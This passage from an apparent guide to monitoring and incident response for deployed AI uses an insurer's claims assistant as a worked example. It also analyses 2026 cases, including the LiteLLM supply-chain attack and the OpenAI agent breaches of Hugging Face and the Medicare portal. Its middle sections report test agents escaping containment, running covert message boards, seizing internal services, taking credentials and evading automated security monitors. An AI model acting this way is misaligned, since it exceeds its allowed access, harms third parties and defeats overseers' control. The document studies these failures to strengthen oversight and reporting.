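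LiteLLM is a free software package that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. On March 24, 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) suggests that the attacker published them using credentials stolen through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their work.

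The malicious code searched each machine for passwords and keys, including those for cloud accounts and databases. It encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that looks official but does not belong to LiteLLM.

FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM in its research product, found the attack by luck. A plugin in one engineer's code editor had installed LiteLLM automatically. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that a bug in the malware made it start endless copies of itself, which crashed the engineer's machine. Without that bug, the theft might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

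LiteLLM says the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is safer to use because PyPI controlled the files. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day to check for the malicious versions.

In that time, people and programs downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 in 152 minutes, so nearly half of the installations took the newest version automatically. The rest specified an older version and were safe. LiteLLM's official ready-made server image was also safe, because its developers had specified the exact version of every package in it.

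If the claims assistant had installed version 1.82.8, its answers would probably have stayed the same, so it would still have passed the check against the reference set. The insurer could have noticed traffic to an unfamiliar address, or blocked it by allowing the assistant to contact only approved addresses. Once the advisory came out, the insurer would have had to replace every password and key on the affected machines, because removing the package would not stop the attacker from using any already copied.

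PyPI recommends a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package. A list of versions alone gives weaker protection because someone might add a malicious file to an old release. Willison (2026) quotes PyPI's announcement that it now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. PyPI believed that no attacker had yet exploited the ability to add files to old releases.

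PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore packages published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have stopped this attack. It would also delay urgent security fixes, so the insurer needs a way to let those through. If everyone waited three days, fewer users would discover malicious packages by accident, as FutureSearch did, so the registry would depend more on researchers who scan new uploads.

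### What bills of materials and signatures can prove

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published in July 2026 with partner agencies from several countries, sets out what information the list should contain.

A software bill of materials for an AI system needs additional entries, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) groups into seven clusters: details of the list itself, models, datasets, infrastructure, security, system properties and performance. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that this guidance is voluntary, but that following it could help a company meet some of its duties under the EU's AI Act. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French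 agency ANSSI expects the guidance to change as the technology does.

The insurer could have used a complete bill of materials to check within minutes whether the claims assistant contained LiteLLM 1.82.8, even if another package had brought it in. Before the advisory, the list would not have helped, because it would have accurately shown a familiar name and a plausible version number. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* emphasizes that the published package did not match LiteLLM's public source code, and a list of names and versions does not reveal that mismatch. The assistant's list would also omit an engineer's code editor, even if that engineer's laptop stored the keys to the assistant.

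A developer who publishes a model's weights can add a digital signature by calculating a hash of the file and signing the hash with a secret key. The insurer can then use the matching public key to check that the file has not changed since somebody with the secret key signed it. This check would expose a file that an attacker had altered on a download site, but it would not show whether the developer trained the model on poisoned data or whether the model can answer questions about insurance.

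A valid signature also doesn't show who used the key. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*, about another package attack in 2026, reports that the attack affected the keys the company uses to sign its apps for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI found no malicious software signed with those keys, but it had to sign and release all its apps again. LiteLLM, which began signing its server images after the March attack, advises customers to get the public key from one unchangeable version of its code, so that an attacker can't substitute a new key.

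An insurer that rents its model has no model file to check, so it must rely on the provider's statements, an outside auditor's report or the model's behavior.

### Contract terms

The Generative AI Profile suggests contract clauses that let a customer evaluate the supplier's processes, require notice of serious incidents and set response times. It also recommends deciding in advance who is liable for incidents and for changes in the system over time. The numbers below are examples of what the insurer might request from its model provider.

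| Term | Request | If the provider refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | 30 days for planned changes to the model or its defaults; six months for retirement | Read the public changelog and run the daily probe |
| Version pinning | A dated model version that stays available for a year | Choose a provider that publishes retirement dates, or an open-weight model |
| Access to logs | The model version and type of server behind each request, for 90 days | Log the version and request number that come with each reply |
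| Incident deadline | Notice within 72 hours of a suspected breach, including one at the provider's own suppliers | Follow the status page and security news, and investigate without waiting for a notice |
| Audit rights | Recent independent audit reports, and permission to red-team the assistant | Ask for the reports that the provider gives all its customers |

Version pinning would not have prevented the Claude faults, because they were in the servers. A provider that adjusts its servers throughout the day also won't announce every change a month ahead. A more realistic contract clause would require the provider to tell customers promptly when it finds that quality has dropped, and to state the share of requests affected.

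Small customers usually have to accept a supplier's standard terms, but they can compare those terms when choosing a supplier. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) is a useful source of questions, although the alliance wrote it for auditors. For example, a customer can ask whether an independent party assesses the provider at least once a year, whether the provider documents what changed from the previous version, and whether it signs its model files and checks them before deployment. The customer can also take a refusal to answer into account.

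A small customer can also limit the harm a bad supplier could do. It can send the model only the part of a client's record that the question requires, give the tool only the permissions it needs, and avoid long contracts that are expensive to leave. Several small insurers could share the cost of testing the same model, or negotiate through their industry association.

### Concentration risk

Concentration risk arises when many organizations depend on the same supplier, so that one failure affects them all at once. Model providers are the obvious example, but a free package can create the same risk. After the attack on the free package LiteLLM, the startup Mercor, which supplies training data to major AI companies, confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Mercor describes itself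 as one of thousands of companies affected, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives a figure of over 2,500 organizations, which is a rough indication at best.

A second supplier helps less if it depends on the same things as the first. Suppose the insurer's main model and its fallback are each unavailable 1 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01 percent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But if half of each model's downtime comes from a shared cloud host, both are down at least 0.5 percent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. The insurer should ask each provider which cloud host it uses, and check whether its own software reaches both models through the same package.

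Even if the fallback runs on a separate host, it may not have enough capacity. When a large provider fails, its other customers also switch to their second choice, and many will have chosen the same one. The insurer's quarterly rehearsal can't reveal this problem, because those customers aren't switching during that hour.

The insurer also can't see errors that it shares with its competitors. Suppose eight insurers rent the same model, which tends to misread a common exclusion for water damage. If one insurer's assistant wrongly turns a customer away, the customer may switch insurers and get the same wrong answer. Each insurer sees only its own refusals, and its baseline already includes the error.

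SR 26-2 advises each bank to consider the aggregate risk of its own models, including several models' reliance on the same data, assumptions or methods. Measuring concentration across an industry means collecting inventories from many companies, and a regulator is in the best position to require them. The OCC, a US bank regulator, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it and its partner agencies planned to request information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. If the agencies ask each bank for its model provider, cloud host and fallback, they could count how many banks would switch to the same fallback.

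## Responding to alerts and reporting incidents

An alert can come from an indicator, a supplier or a person. Suppose the clerk cancels claim 873 on Wednesday, notices that it is the third fence claim that morning, and phones the analyst. The insurer then works through eight steps.

| Step | What the insurer does about the fence claims |
|---|---|
| Confirm | The analyst reads the three traces and finds a passage from the wrong policy in each |
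| Grade severity | Serious, because the assistant is opening claims that the policy does not cover |
| Preserve evidence | Staff save a system snapshot and exempt the affected conversations from deletion |
| Contain | The head of claims switches off the claims tool, and staff restore edition 8 of the documents |
| Inform | The analyst tells the claims handlers and the phone team; affected customers get a correction |
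| Find the cause | Staff ask the fence question repeatedly with each edition on a test system |
| Correct | The owner of the document store repairs the search |
| Verify | Someone else tests fences, bicycles and other excluded items, then watches the canceled claims for two weeks |

Whether staff should confirm a fault or contain it first depends on its severity. Spending ten minutes confirming the fence fault does little harm. But if the alert suggested that the assistant was showing customers each other's medical details, staff should contain the fault first.

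Staff should grade an alert by the worst outcome the evidence hasn't ruled out, and lower the grade as they learn more. AI incidents have no standard severity scale (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026), so one company may call an incident "serious" when another would call it "minor".

They would preserve technical and organizational evidence, the latter including who approved a change and which safeguards were supposed to be in place. The insurer should keep all of it somewhere the assistant cannot write to, because some agents have altered their own transcripts.

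The insurer should treat the clerk's phone call the same way as an automated alarm. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, 38.3 percent of which were reported by people rather than monitors. They also note that mature high-risk fields routinely record near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for recording them. If a clerk catches a fence claim an hour before payment, the insurer should still go through all eight steps.

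### Choosing how to contain a fault

| Measure | Example | Cost | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a feature | The assistant passes fence questions to staff | Small | The fault affects one topic or one kind of input |
| Disable a tool | The assistant answers questions but opens no claims | About 13 clerks a day | The system's actions do the harm |
| Roll back | Staff restore edition 8 | The insurer loses everything else that edition 9 changed | The fault began with a known change, and the insurer still has the old version |
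| Suspend | The chat window closes | About 250 clerks a day, or long queues | Private data is leaking, or nobody knows how far the fault extends |

The insurer will often need more than one of these measures. Disabling the claims tool would stop the false fence claims, but the assistant would still tell customers that fences are covered. Blocking the topic would stop most of those answers but miss a message about "the panels at the back". A rollback would fix both problems if edition 9 caused them, but would not help if the cause was a change the provider made to the model.

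Staff usually have to decide whether to disable the tool before they know if the alert is real. Passing new claims to clerks for an hour takes about four hours of work (1,000 claims a day at six minutes each, divided by 24). Suppose a real fault would leak one customer's medical record in that hour, and the insurer would need 200 hours of work to investigate and put it right. On these figures, disabling the tool is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real is above about 2 percent, so staff should stop it even for an alert that is probably false. The same calculation would not justify suspending the assistant over a rude reply.

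The person on duty must be able to act on that calculation at any hour. The insurer should let any on-call engineer or claims supervisor disable the tool without asking permission, and should never punish anyone for an honest false alarm. Restarting needs more caution, because the pressure to get back to normal is strong. The insurer could require the heads of claims and IT security to approve a restart together, after seeing the verification results. It should also rehearse the shutdown, since an untested switch may not work.

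### Time to detection and time to containment

Time to detection runs from the start of a fault until a person or a monitor detects it. Time to containment runs from detection until the fault can do no further harm. Some organizations measure containment from the start of the fault instead, so a report should define both terms.

Suppose edition 9 went live at 9:00 on Monday, the clerk phoned at 11:20 on Wednesday, and the insurer had disabled the tool and restored edition 8 by 12:05. Detection took 50 hours and 20 minutes, and containment took 45 minutes. If the fault added 20 wrongly opened claims a day, the assistant opened about 42 of them before anyone noticed and about one more before staff stopped it. The insurer would therefore benefit far more from a faster indicator than from a faster shutdown.

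Both numbers can make a poor response look better than it was. An alert counts as detection only if somebody understands what it means, and an organization that stops one symptom may record the incident as contained while the cause is still active. Both problems arose at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, so it had turned off some of the safeguards that protect its customers. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but some got out and searched other companies' systems for the answers to their tasks. An unreleased research model did most of this, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

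In its technical report, OpenAI describes several earlier warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used an improvised message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | One internal team |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert; responders traced it to an evaluation in which agents were using a message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | The responders |
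| July 5 | A second alert followed an outage; responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and took it offline | The leaders of the incident response, who did not know about the message board |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations | |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which disclosed a breach on July 16 |
| July 19 | A third alert led OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation | OpenAI's security team |
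| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach | Both companies |

The alert on June 27 came the day after the agents gained administrator-level control of the internal service, and responders traced it to the right evaluation. Detection was fairly quick, but the run continued for another week, until the agents' heavy use of the service caused it to fail.

The response on July 5 was much stronger. OpenAI preserved the service's storage, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and told its developer about the flaw. But the leaders of that response did not know that an internal team had already seen agents reach the internet in May, or that agents in supposedly separate tests were exchanging messages, which the June responders knew. They could therefore reasonably treat the problem as a flaw in one piece of software. Had they known about the earlier findings, they would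 have had reason to ask whether the agents would look for another way out once the tests resumed.

The agents did so within about a day. OpenAI's repairs had closed the known routes and, as a side effect, erased the message board, but by July 8 agents had regained internet access and set up a new board. OpenAI might have kept the evaluation off for longer if it had based the restart decision on the agents' behavior rather than on the state of the repaired service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, uses the weaker "could have". OpenAI is still reviewing why the information did not travel further, so outsiders cannot tell whether the May team failed to report what it saw or reported it to people who did not act.

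Information also failed to pass between the two companies. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed its breach, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. By then, stolen Hugging Face credentials had been on the agents' message board, inside OpenAI's systems, for six days. The two companies made the connection only on July 20, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

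According to the timestamps in the technical report, the first confirmed compromise at Hugging Face came at 04:38 UTC on July 11, and the alert that led to action came at 12:03 on July 19, so detection took about eight days and seven hours. The intrusion into Hugging Face had ended by then, so OpenAI could no longer limit it. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own cloud systems, including credentials for the security monitoring tool.

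The time to containment depends on which step counts as containment. OpenAI had blocked new runs of the evaluation by July 20 and reported all work with that family of research models shut down by July 23. It then found one more version of the model still running and shut it down on July 29.

Evidence was still needed after containment. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents.

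### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning but had not run them on these evaluations. It now requires them for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

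Under this last rule, a run would stop unless somebody showed that the alert was false. On June 27, by contrast, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. If OpenAI met both targets, a dangerous run would end within about an hour of the first flag, compared with five and a half hours on July 19. OpenAI is also building software that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and tools that let responders stop every run of a given type at once.

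In its remaining changes, OpenAI is defining which behaviors staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. These rules address the failures of May to July more directly than better detection does, because on June 27 OpenAI had an alert and a correct explanation of it.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had tuned those monitors with hindsight to catch this kind of behavior, so the estimate is weaker evidence that they would catch misbehavior nobody has seen before. False alarms are another worry. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis from the think tank cep, quotes the objection that oversight based on models' reasoning first requires solving the base-rate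 problem, which nobody has done. If severe alerts are nearly always false, responders may get into the habit of dismissing them.

The insurer could adopt the 30-minute rule only for critical alerts. Most conversations its nightly classifier flags are harmless, and stopping the assistant for each one would keep it permanently offline.

Automated alerts also need human backup. An independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid people, according to TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

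### The Medicare breach

Another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, and the government didn't learn of it until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) pieces together how the delay happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one government body and turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It got in and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records or personal information.

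OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of past agent runs, so detection took up to 54 days. OpenAI then waited 29 days, until September 10, to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The company emailed an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability".

The agency's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of that inbox. They spent the following working days confirming that the vulnerability was real. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the country's cybersecurity coordinator nine days after the email and three months after the breach.

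Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI's response. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the access and its handling of the response. The company admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

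Services Australia is responsible for some of the nine days, but the form of the notice made a slow response likely. An agency that receives a tip about a vulnerability first checks whether the vulnerability exists. If it learns that someone has already used the vulnerability to take files, it has an incident to deal with. A useful notice gives that fact in its first sentence, along with the date, the affected system and a person to call. The sender should also phone, and keep trying until someone confirms receipt.

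For the insurer, this means keeping a list of emergency contacts at its suppliers, its regulators and any company whose systems the assistant can reach. The first message about an incident can be short and incomplete, because a customer whose data has leaked can change a password without knowing what caused the leak.

### Who must report, to whom and by when

Four sets of rules now cover AI incidents in the EU, California and New York. The deadlines in the table come from Sidhu and colleagues, Fischer and Presta, and TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

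| Rule and who must report | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Market surveillance authorities | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for Annex I, Section A products |
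| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice: providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents; the code also sets a deadline for cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
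| California's SB 53: developers of frontier (the most advanced) models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act: developers of frontier models | The same definition as in California | 72 hours | The state government | The start of 2027 |

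Article 73 follows the same postponed dates as the monitoring duty in Article 72. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the article as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the reporting deadline starts when the provider becomes aware of a possible serious incident and finds that its system caused or probably caused it. The provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later, but it must investigate and take corrective action.

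Because the deadlines run from when a provider becomes aware of an incident, a provider with poor monitoring can meet all of them. If a 15-day rule of this kind had covered the Medicare breach, the 15 days would have started by August 12, when OpenAI recorded the breach, rather than on June 19. OpenAI's 29 days would still have exceeded the limit. But none of the four rules would have directly helped Services Australia, because the reports go to regulators in Europe or the United States, not to the organization whose systems the agent entered.

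Illinois's law, SB 315, has the same 72-hour deadline and starting date as New York's. Fischer and Presta point out that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report when their agents break into other systems.

The state laws cover very little. A critical safety incident falls into one of four categories, and three of them require actual harm:

- someone gets at a model's weights, and death or injury results;
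- a catastrophic risk causes harm, on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubt that the Hugging Face incident fits even the last category, the only one that could apply. It is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or simply used every available means to finish a task. The evaluation was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company, so that condition is probably met. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to satisfy, because the incident caused limited financial damage and no injuries.

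Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot tell whether these conditions hold until it has investigated, even though the purpose of a report is to produce that information. They would require reports of unexpected events, dangerous capabilities and security failures even when no harm has occurred. They would also relax deadlines for most events, or accept a brief notice with details later, so that reporting doesn't interfere with containment. This seems better than the current design, because a government would learn little from reports required only after 50 deaths that it would not learn from the news.

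None of these rules is likely to apply to the insurer, because its claims assistant probably isn't high-risk and its model belongs to someone else. The deadline it is most likely to face comes from the GDPR, which generally gives an organization 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the data protection authority. If the assistant shows one customer another's medical details, that deadline applies whether or not AI caused the leak.

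### Whether the EU duty covers the next such incident

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

The difficulty is the Act's definition of a serious incident. Fischer and Presta, who draw on the Lawfare article, go further and argue that even the Hugging Face attack may fall outside it. Nobody died or was hurt, critical infrastructure kept running, and there was arguably no breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, which would cover such attacks, but the guidance isn't binding, and a company could contest that interpretation in court.

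Incidents that involve no breach or measurable harm are even harder to classify. TNW gives the example of a German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over. OpenAI filed a report with the EU, but nobody has explained which obligation the report was meant to meet. The code of practice has no obvious deadline for reporting unintended model behavior that has no concrete consequences.

Critics have found another gap, in the range of models covered. Article 55 applies to models that a provider has placed on the market, but the main model in the Hugging Face incident was never released. cep adds that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and sees no clear duty to report in this case.

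*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues instead that the Act may cover models that a company uses only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in this incident, and OpenAI sells access to a version of it, so Article 55 might impose a duty to report through that model even if the research model is exempt. That argument would fail if the next incident involved only unreleased models, which is quite possible because developers usually test their most capable models before selling them.

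Incident reporting has been inconsistent so far. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September 2026 that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a separate incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident insufficient and opened an investigation.

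The Commission has tried to make reporting less daunting. Its template for general-purpose models makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has also started asking for information itself. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

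## Documenting findings and having them checked

Most faults never become incidents that anyone has to report to an authority. The insurer still needs a written record of each one, because the next person to test the claims assistant may not be the one who found the fault.

### What a finding record contains

Suppose the insurer moves the assistant to a new version of its hosted model on October 6. A week later, claims handlers marking a random sample of conversations notice that the assistant keeps telling customers with a Standard policy that damage from a hidden leak is not covered. The policy does cover a leak inside a wall or under a floor if the customer reports the leak within 30 days of finding it.

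| Field | Entry for finding 112 |
|---|---|
| Observation | The assistant wrongly tells customers that their policy does not cover hidden leaks |
| Dates | Began October 6; found October 13 |
| Versions | Assistant version 47, with the new model; version 46 had the old model and the same instructions, documents and filters |
| Evidence | 400 marked conversations and two system snapshots, in a restricted folder and exempt from deletion |
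| Measurement | Two handlers marked 200 random hidden-leak conversations from each version without knowing which was which; a third settled nine disagreements |
| Result and uncertainty | Wrong answers rose from 8 of 200 (4 percent) to 26 of 200 (13 percent), a rise of 9 points (95 percent interval: about 4 to 14) |
| Severity | Serious; the analyst proposed "minor" |
| Affected people | Customers who received about 420 wrong answers in eight days (likely range: 290 to 590) |
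| Cause | The model update, since changing only the model on a test system reproduced the rise; nobody knows why the new model misreads the clause |
| Decision and reasons | Return to the old model on October 14; an extra instruction fixed these answers in testing but made the assistant accept leaks that the policy excludes |
| Owner | The head of claims |
| Deadlines | Contact affected customers by October 28; find a lasting fix by January 29, because the old model retires on March 31 |
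| Retest | October 21, by a different handler: 7 of 200 wrong with the old model restored |
| Status | Open |

The number of affected people is an estimate. Customers start about 400 conversations a day about hidden leaks, so there were 3,200 in the eight days, and 13 percent of those is 416. The old model would have given about 128 wrong answers in the same period, but all the affected customers need a correction. Staff can't identify them all from the sample, so they have to read all 3,200 conversations, which takes 160 hours.

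Conversations about hidden leaks make up only 2 percent of the assistant's traffic, so a 9-point rise in their error rate adds less than 0.2 points to the overall error rate. The fault would not have shown up in an average over all conversations.

The insurer also needs a rule for counting failures that recur. Sidhu and colleagues list the question of whether such a failure is one incident or many as an unsolved problem. For its own records, the insurer could open one finding for each cause and record how many conversations it affected. Otherwise, the same fault could appear as one finding in October and 420 in November, depending on who wrote it up.

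### How the documents connect

| Document | What it contains | What finding 112 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring plan | Risks, indicators, thresholds and owners | Adds a weekly marked sample of hidden-leak conversations |
| Finding register | Every finding, open or closed | Adds the record above |
| Change history | Every change to the system, with its date and approver | Links the update of October 6 and its reversal to the finding |
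| Periodic report | Results for a month or quarter, written for the board | Lists the finding as open, with its age |
| Accepted-risk decisions | Faults the insurer has chosen to tolerate, with the reasons and an end date | Tolerates the old model's 4 percent error rate until January 29 |
| Technical documentation or system card | What the system is for, how well it works and its known limits | Gives the error rate for hidden leaks |

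A system card is a document, often public, in which a developer describes a system's abilities, tests and limits.

The links between these documents help prevent people from repeating mistakes. An engineer who proposes the same model update in December can follow the links from the change history to find out why the insurer reversed it. The end date on an accepted risk also matters, because without one a temporary exception can become permanent when the person who granted it changes jobs.

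Teams easily forget to revise the technical documentation, because they wrote it for the launch. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires the provider to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists its contents, which include the monitoring plan required by Article 72 and a detailed description of how the provider will evaluate the system's performance after release. The provider must also describe how people monitor and control the system, its expected accuracy (including for the particular groups it is meant for), foreseeable unintended outcomes, and relevant changes over its lifetime. A provider could meet the requirement for a plan without including any monitoring results, but it would be hard to keep the accuracy figures current without them.

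SR 26-2, the US guidance for banks, is much briefer and doesn't prescribe a format for documentation. According to the Federal Reserve, documentation helps a bank maintain continuity of operations, track recommendations, responses and exceptions, and manage repairs. If an urgent need puts a model into use before validation is finished, the bank should tell the relevant people about the model's limits, and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. The insurer could attach similar conditions to every accepted risk.

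### Tests that found nothing, missed checks and disagreements

Suppose an insurer's staff read 300 random conversations with its AI assistant in each of five months and find no harm. Each sample alone rules out a harm rate much above 1 percent. If the assistant has not changed over those months, the 1,500 conversations together rule out a rate much above 0.2 percent. If the insurer records only failures, it can't make this calculation, and when it finds one harmful conversation in the sixth month, it won't know whether that is one in 300 or one in 1,800.

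A passed test can also expose a weakness in the test. The new model passed the reference set on October 5, but the set had only two questions about hidden leaks, both clearly worded. Comparing that pass with finding 112 shows that the set needs more questions about hidden leaks.

The insurer can estimate how many wrong answers result from a missed check. Handlers were due to mark the sample on October 8, but two of them were ill, which delayed the work until October 13. At 400 conversations a day and 9 extra errors per hundred, the five-day delay led to about 180 more wrong answers. The register should have an entry for every scheduled check, even if it is only "not done", because a blank looks the same as a check that found nothing.

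AI developers have this problem too. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company then retroactively revised its assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk. Readers had relied on the earlier assessment, which assumed there was no such gap.

The disagreement over the severity of finding 112 is also worth keeping in the record. The analyst proposed "minor" because that is the red-team scale's grade for wrong answers that involve no action. The head of claims chose "serious" because customers were losing money that the insurer owed them. The scale was written for attacks and fits this fault badly, which the insurer might not have noticed if the record contained only the final grade.

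Over time, such notes also show whose warnings are reliable. A company needs to know this when its testers feel uneasy about a release, as OpenAI's did before the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

### How to tell a useful report from an empty one

| What to look for | Empty version | Useful version |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Staff found 26 wrong answers | Staff found 26 wrong answers in 200 random conversations about hidden leaks |
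| Coverage | We monitor every conversation | A classifier checks all 20,000 a day and people read 200; nobody has checked conversations in other languages |
| Version | The assistant had some problems in October | Version 47 ran from October 6 to 14, and version 46 before and after |
| Result | Canceled claims stayed below the threshold | Canceled claims peaked at 3.4 percent, against a threshold of 3.5 |
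| Open items | Most findings are closed | 14 are open, three are past their deadline, and the oldest is 210 days old |

The average age of findings can hide neglected ones. If staff close 40 easy findings in ten days each and leave one difficult finding open for 210 days, the average is about 15 days. The board should ask for the age of the oldest finding and the number of overdue findings, and check whether anyone has moved a deadline.

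A report can include quantitative evidence and still be unsound. Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, used a staff survey as evidence about the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found that its conclusion was not adequately supported. The survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

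### What can be shared, and with whom

The insurer can safely send the provider of its model the test questions about hidden leaks, which use invented customers, along with both models' answers. The provider needs the version names and success rates, but not real customers' messages. A provider that confirms a fault can tell all its deployers which versions have the fault and how to test for it, without naming the company that reported it.

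A regulator with a legal right to the evidence may need the full record, including personal data. The public has more use for the error rate, the dates, the number of people affected and what the insurer did for them. Conversations may not be publishable even with names removed, since a message about a burst pipe in a named village may identify the household. If red teamers find a way to open claims on other people's policies, the insurer should withhold the method until it has fixed the weakness, but it can still publish the number and age of its unfixed weaknesses.

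Public incident databases let organizations learn from each other's failures. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and covers alleged harm and near harm to people, property or the environment. The OECD's monitor finds incidents by scanning reputable news media, so finding 112 would appear there only if a journalist wrote about it. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes but that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. A count of one type of incident is therefore not a reliable measure of how common that type is.

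Companies share little of this information. For the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, held working groups and a workshop and then reviewed what model providers disclose. (Foundation models are large general-purpose models that others build on.) They identified four practices:

- sharing information on how people use the models;
- enabling research on effects such as job changes and energy use;
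- reporting incidents and violations of the provider's policies;
- sharing user feedback.

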